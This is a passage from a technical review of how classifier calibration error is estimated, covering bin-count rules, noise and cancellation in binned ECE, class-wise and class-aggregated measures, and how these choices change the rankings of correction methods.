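As B grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to N^(1/3). The sum then shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The bound for equal-mass bins has extra terms because the bin boundaries depend on the data, but it gives the same rates.

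Earlier analyses covered only equal-mass bins and bounded the noise in each bin separately, which gave a bound on the expected error proportional to B/√N. Futami and Fujisawa analyze all bins together and get a bound proportional to √(B/N), the same dependence on B and N as in the noise-floor formula.

The cube-root rule is a better guide to scaling the number of bins than to choosing it for a particular test set, because the best number depends on the unknown L. For L = 1, minimizing the bound gives 23 bins for 1,000 predictions and 49 for 10,000, while the plain cube roots are 10 and 22. The bound is also very loose. At its minimum it is 0.27 for 1,000 predictions and 0.12 for 10,000, larger than most calibration errors researchers want to measure. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with this bound would take about 19 million predictions. With 15 bins and 10,000 predictions, the noise term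 alone is 0.046, five times the floor of 0.009 calculated above for confidences around 0.9.

It also rests on three assumptions:

- The outcome has two values. ECE for the predicted class fits this condition if the outcome is "right" or "wrong".
- The confidences vary continuously. Vote shares do not.
- L is finite and not too large. In the example from Nixon and colleagues, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 between confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, so L would have to be at least 17, and the bound for ten bins would exceed 1.

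Without the third assumption, no estimator is reliable. Chatterjee and Barber show that if a classifier's outputs cover some interval around a value c, any estimator of the squared calibration error, binned or not, has a worst-case bias across populations of at least c(1 − c)/2. For c = 0.5 this is 0.125, whatever the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa find that binning keeps the same slow rate even when accuracy varies more smoothly with confidence, because it still replaces each confidence with a bin average. Other methods of estimating a curve can in principle exploit smoothness.

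#### Rules for the number of bins in practice

Chatterjee and Barber call the noise in binned estimates an "irreducible statistical bias". It disappears with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. With one bin for every 20 predictions, their formula for evenly spread confidences gives a perfectly calibrated classifier a squared calibration error of about 1/120 at any sample size, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.09.

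One study compared four rules for setting the number of bins (ten bins, √N, the cube root of N, and N/20, where N is the sample size) on simulated data, where the true squared calibration error could be calculated. Accuracy followed a smooth curve in one simulation, had ten alternating spikes and dips in another, and oscillated with increasing frequency in a third. The N/20 rule gave an error that persisted as the sample grew. Ten bins failed when accuracy oscillated, because opposite errors cancelled within each bin. The square root and cube root rules became accurate with enough data, but they needed much larger samples when the curve was more complicated.

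Results on real classifiers were less consistent. The two researchers used samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews to test four pretrained language models that classify reviews as positive or negative, and compared the binned estimates with a corrected reference estimate from 50,000 reviews. N/20 was again too high. Ten bins worked well for two models and inconsistently for the other two. The square-root rule approached the reference value gradually, and the cube-root rule still had a noticeable error for two models. Because the reference is itself an estimate, this test is weaker evidence than the simulations, but no rule worked best throughout in either setting.

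#### Detecting an error is different from measuring it

In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) derives the largest number of bins that still allows a reliable test of whether a model is miscalibrated at all. The result applies to models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, such as a temperature, rather than class probabilities. For each case, the test uses the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calibration error ε is the total area between their actual density and a flat one.

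For n test cases and a permitted risk R, the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities, the maximum number of bins is

n²ε⁴ / (8[Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²), rounded down.

Kipnis applies this to 5,000 cases whose density oscillates around the flat line 50 times, with ε = 0.127 and R = 0.1. The maximum is 303 bins, while the cube root of the sample size is about 17. Too few bins would hide the error completely in this example. With 50 bins, each one covers a full oscillation, and with 100, each one runs from a peak to a trough. In both cases the deviations within each bin cancel, so the measured error is zero. With 303 bins, about 96% of the error is visible. Beyond the maximum, the test loses power because each bin holds too few cases.

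The maximum number of bins in the formula depends strongly on the size of the error. For ε = 0.05 and the same number of cases, it falls from 303 to seven. A test can therefore use many narrow bins when the error is large, but it can detect a small error only if that error extends over wide ranges. These numbers do not transfer directly to the ECE of a classifier, although the same trade-off between resolution and noise applies.

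The best number of bins also falls when the evaluator has less information. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that hides its probabilities and reveals only whether each one exceeds a chosen threshold. With N examples, B bins and one query per example, each threshold is tested on only about N/B examples. The noise part of the paper's bound on the squared estimation error rises from B/N to B³/N, and the best bin count becomes proportional to the fifth root of N instead of the cube root. For 10,000 examples, these roots are about 6 and 22. The bound is an upper bound on the error of one estimator, and the paper leaves open whether another could do better.

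### Does the number of bins change which model looks best?

The number of bins can change how methods rank, which matters more than a distortion that affects them all equally. Nixon and colleagues used 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins to rank methods for correcting the probabilities of a Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins. They therefore recommend equal-mass bins, but even a correlation of 0.59 means that the order of the methods often changed with the number of bins.

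Other choices mattered too:

| Choice | Average rank correlation across bin counts |
|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | 0.59 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.37 |
| All class probabilities | 0.60 |
| Predicted class only | 0.36 |
| Absolute gaps | 0.54 |
| Squared gaps | 0.43 |

The standard ECE uses the less stable choice in the first two pairs and the more stable one in the third. The result for squared gaps qualifies the same researchers' recommendation to use them. Squared gaps may be more sensitive to the number of bins because every occupied bin adds noise, even if it holds few predictions, but the experiment did not test this.

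Realistic amounts of noise could produce such changes in rank. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the noise floor for a calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy is at most about 0.006 with ten equal-mass bins and 0.012 with 50. Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.024 for the uncorrected network and 0.007 after one of the corrections. Differences between good corrections are smaller still, so noise can change their order. The methods are tested on the same images, so they share some of the noise, and the floor overstates its effect on comparisons between them.

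Bin boundaries can have more abrupt effects when a language model rates its own confidence, because the ratings cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer 1,000 MMLU questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only 23 different numbers. The three most common made up 83% of the ratings, and the most common, 95, made up 41%.

The ECE with equal-width bins depended on how many there were, and less so when the model used a coarser scale:

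| Confidence scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, doubling the number of bins from ten to 20 raised the ECE by 24%, although the article's text puts the change at about 13%. The model's answers and ratings were the same in both calculations. Since the 20 bins split each of the original ten in half, the whole increase must come from gaps between confidence and accuracy that had opposite signs and offset each other in the wider bins. For example, if each bin includes its upper edge, ratings of 95 and 100 share a bin when there are ten bins but not when there are 20. Some of these gaps may be real, and others may be noise in rarely used ratings.

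The increase stops once every possible rating has its own bin. On the scale from 0 to 20, this happens with about 20 bins, which helps explain why the first row of the table varies so little.

The three scales kept the same order at every bin count, with 0 to 20 best and 0 to 100 worst, unlike the corrections that Nixon and colleagues ranked. But the order can change when the scales are compared at different bin counts. The 0 to 50 scale has an ECE of 0.085 with 20 bins, higher than the 0.082 of the 0 to 100 scale with ten. Comparing results from two papers that used different bin counts could therefore reverse the order of these two scales, even if both papers used the same ratings.

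### What happens when the test set shrinks?

Gruber and Buettner use their formula for the expected gap to show that the average ECE falls as the test set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fall is steepest for well-calibrated models because their real error is small relative to the noise. Simulations of models with perfect, mediocre and bad calibration matched these predictions.

They then used stored outputs from published image networks to recalculate several calibration measures on test sets of different sizes. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, they divided each result by the value for all 10,000 test images. The binned measures rose as the test set shrank, whereas an unbiased measure would give a flat line. Two measures that use no bins remained stable. One of them, the square root of the Brier score, is an upper limit for calibration error rather than an estimate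 of it.

Sample size also affected how much correcting a network's probabilities appeared to help. Gruber and Buettner fitted three correction methods in advance, including temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. They then varied only the size of the test set. For the common measures, the estimated improvement was generally smaller on smaller test sets, and sometimes it was negative, so the correction appeared to have made calibration worse.

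Noise explains the general pattern because it inflates the corrected network's ECE more than the uncorrected network's. In the earlier table, removing a true error of 0.05 lowers the average ECE by 0.041 with 10,000 predictions but by only 0.024 with 1,000.

A negative improvement can arise when cancellation and noise act together. Consider a classifier with three groups of predictions:

| Share of predictions | Confidence before correction | Accuracy |
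|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.945 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.909 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.69 |

The true calibration error is 0.060. With ten equal-width bins, however, all three groups fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.90, so cancellation halves the error to 0.030. A perfect correction would replace each confidence with the accuracy beside it. The predictions then occupy three bins instead of one, which removes the cancellation but adds noise. If the test set contains the groups in these proportions, the average results are as follows:

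| | True error | Average ECE, 100 predictions | Average ECE, 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| After correction | 0 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

With 100 predictions, the perfect correction appears to make calibration slightly worse. With 10,000, it appears to help, but the measured improvement of 0.026 is less than half the real one. More data removed most of the noise in the second row but could not remove the cancellation in the first.

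A larger test set also does not remove the error caused by wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random. A calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.97 would then have a measured accuracy of about 0.95, and the gap of about 0.02 would remain at any test set size. This gap is about twice the noise floor for 15 bins and 10,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that averaging the labels of several annotators, or taking a majority vote, does not generally remove such an error. They correct for it by estimating how often each annotator mislabels each class. Their upper bound on the total error has three parts, which come from binning, sampling and the estimated mislabelling rates. The cube-root rule for the number of bins balances only the first two.

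## How is calibration error measured for each class separately?

The standard ECE uses only the largest of the K probabilities in each vector. Class-wise measures compare the predicted probabilities for each class with how often that class occurs, then average the results over the classes. They can detect errors that ECE misses, but they spread the same test set over many more bins.

### What does top-class ECE leave out?

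In the clinic described earlier, 90% of patients have condition A, 7% have B and 3% have C. Suppose a classifier outputs (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) for every patient, which swaps the probabilities of B and C. Its top prediction is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.90, so its ECE is zero. But a doctor who has ruled out A and relies on these probabilities would test for C before B, even though B is more common.

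The probabilities that ECE ignores matter more when the classifier is unsure, because the second-highest one can be almost 0.5. Nixon and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST with 40 levels of random label noise. As the noise increased, the classifiers became less confident, the correct label more often ranked second or third, and ECE left out a growing share of the probabilities large enough to matter.

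ECE can also miss errors in the top predictions themselves when the errors for different classes have opposite signs. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, give the example of a small neural network trained on a three-class dataset of 625 examples. The reliability diagram for its top predictions showed only small gaps. Separate diagrams for each class showed that the probabilities for class 1 were too low, while those for the other two classes were too high between 0.2 and 0.5 and too low above that. These errors seem to have offset each other in the diagram for the top predictions.

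Corrections that treat all classes alike can leave such errors in place. Kull and colleagues applied one such correction, temperature scaling, to a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They then drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, which made it calibrated for those labels by construction. The ECE was higher than with the real labels in 170 of the sets (p = 0.017), so the test did not reject top-class calibration at the 1% level, but the same kind of test did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001).

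### Static calibration error and classwise ECE

Static calibration error (SCE), which Nixon and colleagues introduced, treats each class as a two-class problem: class k against all the others. For each class, it sorts all N inputs into B equal-width bins by their probability for that class:

SCE = (1/K) · Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk/N) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|.

Here n_bk is the number of inputs whose probability for class k falls in bin b, and conf(b,k) is the mean of those probabilities. The term acc(b,k) is the fraction of those inputs that belong to class k, whatever the top prediction was, so it is not an accuracy despite its name.

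The classifier gives every input a probability for every class, so each class's bins together hold all N inputs and their weights add up to 1. The weights add up to K over all K classes, so dividing by K turns the sum into an average. Each cell (one bin of one class) is then weighted by its share of all N × K probabilities. The clinic's classifier has class errors of 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so its SCE is 0.027.

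Kull and colleagues proposed the same measure under the name "classwise ECE". Their printed formula mixes up the class and bin indices, but their description in words matches SCE.

Dividing by K makes the result small when there are many classes. The gap in a cell cannot exceed the sum of its observed frequency and its mean probability. Averaged over all inputs, the frequencies of the K classes sum to 1, and so do their probabilities, so SCE is at most 2/K. This limit is 0.2 for ten classes, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 5.95% and an SCE of 0.22% for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The much lower SCE does not mean that the network's other probabilities are better calibrated.

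Some papers appear to add up the errors for each class without dividing by the number of classes. Kull and colleagues report a classwise ECE of 0.42 for an uncorrected network on CIFAR-100, but the average over 100 classes cannot exceed 0.02. The reported value is probably the sum, in which case the average is 0.0042.

Nixon and colleagues write that, with unlimited data and bins, SCE is zero only if the model is calibrated. This is true for class-wise calibration but not for the other kinds. In the earlier example of 40 inputs in four groups, SCE is zero if each distinct probability gets its own bin, but ECE is 0.025, so SCE cannot replace ECE.

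### Adaptive calibration error

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses R equal-mass bins, or "ranges", for each class:

ACE = (1/(KR)) · Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|.

Every range holds N/R of the N inputs, so the bin-size weight is always 1/R and factors out of the sum. ACE is otherwise the same average as SCE, with the same limit of 2/K.

The position of the bin edges can still reverse a method's ranking. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues compared training methods for the same type of network on CIFAR-100. LogitNorm, which controls the size of the logits during training, had the worst ECE (67.80%) and the worst ACE (1.59%) but the best SCE (0.04%).

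They do not explain the contrast, but it probably comes from the equal-width bins. The network was right on 69.89% of the images, so an ECE of 67.80% suggests an average top confidence of about 2%, compared with 1% for a uniform guess. Nearly all its probabilities would then fall in the lowest of the 15 bins, which ends at 0.067. In that bin, each class has a mean probability of about 1% and a true frequency of 1%, so the gap between them is close to zero.

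ACE divides the same probabilities into ranges by rank. Suppose the highest of 15 ranges for a class contains 90 of the class's 100 test images. The class then makes up 13.5% of the inputs in that range, but the mean probability assigned to it there is perhaps 1.5%. If every class is like this, ACE is about 1.6%, close to the reported value.

ACE has the opposite weakness when a network is confident. With ten ranges and 10,000 test images, the highest range for a CIFAR-100 class holds 1,000 images, but only 100 test images belong to the class. That range may run from almost 0 to almost 1, so errors at very different confidences can cancel out. The other nine ranges cover only tiny probabilities. Nixon and colleagues saw the range boundaries cluster near zero during training on Fashion-MNIST.

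### What a threshold changes

Thresholded ACE applies the ACE formula only to probabilities above a small value ε, such as 0.01 or 0.001. At most 99 probabilities in a vector can exceed 0.01, so on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that threshold removes at least 90% of the probabilities.

The result is a different quantity, the calibration error among classes that the classifier predicts to be reasonably likely. Suppose that a classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.002 for 900 of 1,000 patients, and that 18 of those 900 have it. The true frequency is 0.02, ten times the predicted probability, and this gap adds 0.016 to the disease's class error. A threshold of 0.01 excludes all 900 predictions and so removes their contribution to the error.

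Nixon and colleagues point out that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter much more for a rare disease than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301. Using a threshold to exclude small probabilities makes sense when there are so many near-zero values that they would dominate the calibration error, but not when the classifier's purpose is to predict rare events.

A threshold can also remove too many predictions. On the MNIST training set, the network fitted the examples so closely that the lower end of the lowest range often rose to 0.99 or more. Thresholded ACE then covers almost the same predictions as ECE.

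### Many cells, few useful predictions

With ten bins per class, ten classes give 100 cells and 100 classes give 1,000. The average cell holds N/10 probabilities in both cases, because each class adds N probabilities and ten cells. But nearly all the probabilities from the extra classes are close to zero.

The following table shows a plausible distribution for one CIFAR-100 class, which contains 100 of the 10,000 test images. The last two columns apply the noise formula from the previous section to a perfectly calibrated classifier.

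| Probability for the class | Images per cell | Expected gap per cell | Total contribution to the class error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 (one cell) | 9,873 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (eight cells) | 9 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 to 1 (one cell) | 55 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

The eight middle cells hold 0.7% of the images but produce about 70% of the noise. If every class had this distribution, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average SCE of about 0.0012. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report 0.0022 for CIFAR-100, which is less than twice that. Their 15 bins would raise the noise further, so a large part of such a score could be noise.

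### How equal class weights treat rare classes

SCE and ACE give each class a weight of 1/K, however common it is. In the clinic, condition C has a third of the weight, although only 3% of patients have it. If the classes were weighted by frequency, the calibration error for C would barely affect the result.

Equal weights still do not make a rare class as influential as a common one, because the gaps are absolute. Compare two classifiers that each give every patient the same output:

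| Output for A, B, C | Class errors for A, B, C | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0.07, 0.00) | 0.03, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.02 |
| (0.87, 0.10, 0.03) | 0.03, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.02 |

The upper classifier rules out a disease that 3% of patients have, while the lower one only overstates the probability of B, yet both have the same SCE. Missing a rare class completely adds at most the frequency of that class to its class error, so users who care about rare classes need to compare each class error with the frequency of that class.

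Equal weights have a much stronger effect when a measure splits only the top predictions by class. The "top-label ECE" in MAPIE's *metrics calibration* weights each bin by its share of one label's predictions, not of the whole test set, and then averages equally over the labels. Suppose a classifier predicts one label 990 times with a gap of 0.01 and another ten times with a gap of 0.20. Weighting the labels by their number of predictions gives 0.012, while weighting them equally gives 0.105. The higher value draws attention to the rare label, but ten predictions are weak evidence. With ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated label would have an average gap of about 0.07.

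### Does splitting by class change which correction looks best?

Nixon and colleagues tested this with histogram binning, a correction that replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on separate validation data. The class-conditional version calculates these accuracies separately for each class. They scored both versions by ECE and by "class-conditional ECE", which uses only the top prediction but bins predictions separately for each predicted class.

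| Dataset and measure | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Class-conditional histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.0245 | 0.0070 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional ECE | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | 0.0189 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.0669 | 0.0147 | 0.0831 |
| ImageNet, class-conditional ECE | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | 0.1561 |

On ImageNet, ordinary histogram binning reduced ECE by 78% but class-conditional ECE by only 19%. The paper's results show that ECE underestimates the error after histogram binning, although its captions state that ECE "overestimates" it. Class-conditional histogram binning gave a higher ECE than no correction, but the lowest class-conditional ECE of all.

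On both datasets, each correction scores better on the measure that matches its design. Nixon and colleagues argue from this that ECE makes ordinary histogram binning look better than it is, but the same objection applies to class-conditional ECE and class-conditional binning. The experiment shows that which correction scores better can depend on the measure, but not which measure is right.

Noise is also a serious problem for the ImageNet scores, since the standard validation set has only 50 images per class. Suppose a network predicts a class 50 times, with 26 predictions at a confidence near 0.97 and the other 24 spread evenly over eight lower bins. Even with perfect calibration, the network's average class error would be about 0.12. Much of the 0.1810 score after histogram binning may therefore come from sparse cells.

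#### Thirty-two measures, eight corrections

In a broader comparison, Nixon and colleagues combined five yes-or-no choices into 32 measures:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- the top prediction or all classes
- classes together or apart
- no threshold or a threshold of 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

They used each measure to rank eight corrections of the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Six of the eight came first on at least one measure. The ranks on four of the measures show how far the results differed:

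| Correction | ECE | SCE | ACE | Thresholded ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional histogram binning | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrap histogram binning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to ECE | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Neural network scaling | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

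The rankings by SCE and ACE differ only in the order of the two kinds of temperature scaling, so the type of bin hardly mattered in that comparison. The threshold mattered much more. It moved isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences, from last place to third, and temperature scaling from third to seventh. The choice between absolute and squared gaps could matter just as much. With equal-width bins, top predictions, separate classes and no threshold, class-conditional histogram binning came first by absolute gaps and last by squared gaps.

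These are rankings of one network on one dataset, without error bars, so noise may have decided part of the order.

#### The case for separating classes

Nixon and colleagues mainly argue that systematic errors in different classes can cancel when a measure pools them. They found that the ACE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 varied considerably between classes, which a single top-class score cannot show. Separating the classes also made rankings more stable when they changed the number of bins, raising the average rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

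Their comparison of how well different measures agree on the ranking of ten models supports separating the classes less strongly than the argument about cancellation does. Measures that separate the classes had a lower average correlation than those that pool them on CIFAR-10 (0.52 against 0.62) and Fashion-MNIST (0.17 against 0.23), and a higher one only on MNIST (0.19 against 0.12).

They are more cautious about equal-mass bins because these bins are wide where predictions are sparse. Using a very large number of bins would keep dissimilar confidences apart, but they concede that this makes the result harder to interpret and noisier in every bin, including those that were already narrow enough.

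### Two different measures called SCE

"SCE" does not always refer to the formula above, which keeps the classes separate. Kirsch and Gal report that the widely used implementation in robustness_metrics, a Google software library, pools the classes before it calculates the gaps, which makes it equivalent to the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). *Metrics Module*, the documentation for another library, calibration_toolbox, gives the formula above.

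Measuring calibration error for each class separately can give a very different result from pooling the classes. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 on some inputs and gives class 2 a probability of 0.3 on equally many. Class 1 is the true class for 40% of the first group, and class 2 is the true class for 20% of the second. Each class then has a gap of 0.1 between its mean probability and its frequency. Pooling the classes gives a mean probability and a frequency of 0.3, so the gap is zero.

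Kirsch and Gal also define a "class-wise calibration error", which computes the error for each class separately and sums the results without dividing by K. For the same predictions and bins, it is 10 times as large as SCE on CIFAR-10 and 100 times as large on CIFAR-100.

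## How does pooling bins across classes work, and what can it hide?

Class-aggregated calibration groups predictions by their probability and ignores which class each one refers to. In the iris example, it pools the flowers that have a probability of 0.2 for virginica with those that have 0.2 for setosa or versicolor. Calibration then requires the named species to be the true one in 20% of these predictions. Jiang and colleagues introduced this definition for their work on ensembles. They write it as

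Σₖ P(Y = k, pₖ(X) = q) / Σₖ P(pₖ(X) = q) = q, for every q.

The denominator is the number of image-class pairs with probability q, and the numerator is the number of those pairs in which the class is the true one. An image with the output (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) therefore contributes two pairs at q = 0.4.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the class frequencies at q. If every class is calibrated separately, all these frequencies equal q, and so does their average. Class-wise calibration therefore implies class-aggregated calibration, but the average can also equal q when the individual frequencies do not.

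The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) adds up the deviations:

CACE = ∫ |f(q) − q| · w(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1.

Here f(q) is the left-hand side of the definition, and w(q) = Σₖ P(pₖ(X) = q) is the weight of q. For vote shares, which take only a few values, the integral becomes a sum.

### The estimator, step by step

To estimate CACE from N test images and K classes, Jiang and colleagues proceed as follows:

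1. Record the ensemble's probability for every class on every image. This gives N × K pairs, of which N are "true" because each image has one true class.
2. Sort the pairs of each class into ten equal-width bins.
3. Merge the K class bins that cover the same interval.
4. In each merged bin b, compute the fraction of true pairs, acc(b), and the mean probability, conf(b).
5. Multiply the absolute gap between the two by the number of pairs in the bin, n_b, divided by the number of images, and add the results.

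As a formula,

CACE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Sorting by class first does not affect the result, so a program can put all N × K pairs straight into ten bins. Ties for the top class don't affect it either, because the estimator never selects a top prediction.

Suppose ten networks each vote for one of three classes on 1,000 images. They all agree on 700 images and are right on 665 of them. On the other 300, six networks vote for one class and four for another. The true class is the one with six votes on 150 of these images, the one with four votes on 105, and the one with no votes on 45.

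| Vote share | Pairs | True pairs | Fraction true | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 80 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 1.7 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 105 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 700 | 665 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.7 | 0.035 |

The CACE is 0.160. ECE uses only the last two rows, which contain the top predictions, and equals 0.065.

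The printed formula for the bins includes each lower edge and excludes each upper edge. Read literally, it leaves out a vote share of exactly 1, which is the share a unanimous ensemble gives its chosen class. Any program that implements the formula has to include 1 in the last bin.

### How much noise does pooling remove?

Jiang and colleagues pool the classes because few probabilities fall near 0.5. Suppose each of ten classes has 20 pairs with a probability near 0.45. The fraction of true pairs in one class has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.11. Pooling the classes gives 200 pairs and a standard error of 0.035. Pooling K equally filled class bins divides the standard error by √K, the same gain as collecting K times as many test images.

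This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but pairs from the same image are not. If an image has the output (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), at most one of the first two classes can be the true one. Suppose all 200 pairs come from 100 such images, and the probabilities are correct. Each image then adds one true pair to the bin with probability 0.9, and otherwise none. The standard error is then 0.015, less than half the value given by the formula for independent pairs.

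That extra precision does not mean more information about each class. If the first class were the true class for 90% of these images and the second for none, the fraction of true pairs would still be 0.45. The bin would look perfectly calibrated, although the probability for each class would be wrong by 0.45.

Image-class pairs from the same image also make different bins depend on each other. With two classes, every pair with a predicted probability of 0.7 has a partner at 0.3, and exactly one of the two classes is correct. The lower half of a pooled reliability diagram therefore mirrors the upper half and adds no evidence.

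Error bars need to reflect these links. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes bootstrapping, which recomputes a measure on many new datasets drawn from the original one with replacement. For CACE, each draw should take an image with all K of its probabilities, because drawing individual pairs would break the links and give the wrong standard error.

### Weights that add up to the number of classes

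Every image contributes K pairs, but the estimator divides by the number of images, so the weights add up to K, which is 3 in the example. Dividing by the number of pairs instead would give 0.160/3 = 0.053. With 100 classes, the same choice changes the result a hundredfold, so a pooled error is hard to interpret unless the paper states the divisor.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, use the same estimator for language models, where the classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. They too divide by the number of samples. But their definition of the population value uses different weights. It imagines drawing a token at random from the model's predicted distribution, which makes a token with probability 0.6 six times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.1. Each value q then has a weight of q · w(q), and these weights add up to 1. In the voting example,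 the definition gives

0.035 × 1 + 0.030 × 0.6 + 0.015 × 0.4 + 0.080 × 0 = 0.059,

while the estimator gives 0.160. More data would not close this difference.

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, weight by probability in the estimator as well. They argue that it is incorrect and uninformative to treat all the token probabilities as independent predictions. Their "weighted ECE" multiplies each pair's error by its probability before adding up the errors in a bin:

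(1/N) · Σ_b |Σ p · (t − p)|,

where the inner sum covers the pairs in bin b, p is a pair's probability, and t is 1 for a true pair and 0 otherwise.

Weighting by probability keeps thousands of nearly impossible tokens from dominating the pair count, but it gives no weight to a true class whose predicted probability was zero. The same paper unintentionally illustrates this problem when it compares the outputs (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), where the first token is the true one. The first output is clearly better, and the paper reports a weighted ECE of 0.42 for it and 0.50 for the second. But the three terms for the first output are 0.24, 0.01 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50, so both outputs have the same weighted ECE, while their CACE values differ, at 1.2 and 2.0.

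### Why a single bin always gives zero

If all pairs go into one bin, the mean probability is 1/K, because each image's K probabilities add up to 1. The fraction of true pairs is also 1/K, because each image has one true class. The gap is therefore zero for every classifier, however poor.

Kirsch and Gal remark that a single bin would instead give the difference between the average probability of the true class, E[p_Y(X)], and the average sum of squared probabilities, E[Σₖ pₖ(X)²]. The second average is what the first would be if the true classes followed the ensemble's probabilities. In the voting example the averages are 0.797 and 0.856, which differ by 0.059, but CACE with one bin is zero. The remark would be correct for Kumar and Sarawagi's measure, because multiplying each error by its probability produces these two averages.

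The same argument applies to CACE with any number of bins. Across all bins, the probabilities and the true pairs each sum to N, so the total surplus of true pairs in some bins equals the total shortfall in others. In the example, the shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 have 15, 30 and 35 fewer true pairs than predicted, and the share of 0 has 80 more. Half of CACE therefore comes from overconfident bins and half from underconfident ones.

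So no single bin can contribute more than half of CACE. This matters most for the lowest bin. With 100 classes, at least 90 of each image's probabilities are below 0.1, so the lowest of ten bins has a weight of at least 90 out of 100. But its gap is usually tiny. Suppose that, over 10,000 images, the probabilities in the higher bins add up to 500 more than the number of true pairs in those bins. The lowest bin must then have 500 more true pairs than its probabilities add up to, spread over at least 900,000 pairs. Its gap is at most 0.0006, and it contributes 0.05 to CACE, the same as the other bins combined.

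### Why CACE cannot exceed 2

Jiang and colleagues state that CACE can lie anywhere between 0 and K, because each gap is at most 1 and the weights add up to K. Kirsch and Gal prove that it is at most 2, so K is a valid upper limit, but CACE can't reach it when there are more than two classes.

In their proof, Kirsch and Gal rewrite CACE as a comparison of the distributions of two quantities, S and T. For each image, S is the probability that the ensemble gave to the true class, and T is the probability it gave to a class drawn at random according to the ensemble's own probabilities.

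The numerator in the definition of class-aggregated calibration, Σₖ P(Y = k, pₖ(X) = q), is the probability that S equals q. The ensemble draws a class of probability q with probability q, so q · Σₖ P(pₖ(X) = q) is the probability that T equals q. Multiplying the gap by its weight therefore leaves

CACE = Σ_q |P(S = q) − P(T = q)|,

with an integral over densities if the probabilities vary continuously. In the voting example:

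| Vote share q | P(S = q) | P(T = q) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.035 |

Each distribution adds up to 1, so the differences add up to at most 2. Half their sum is the total variation distance, a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how far apart two distributions are. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.08, and the event is a vote share of zero, which the true class had on 8% of the images and a class drawn from the votes can never have.

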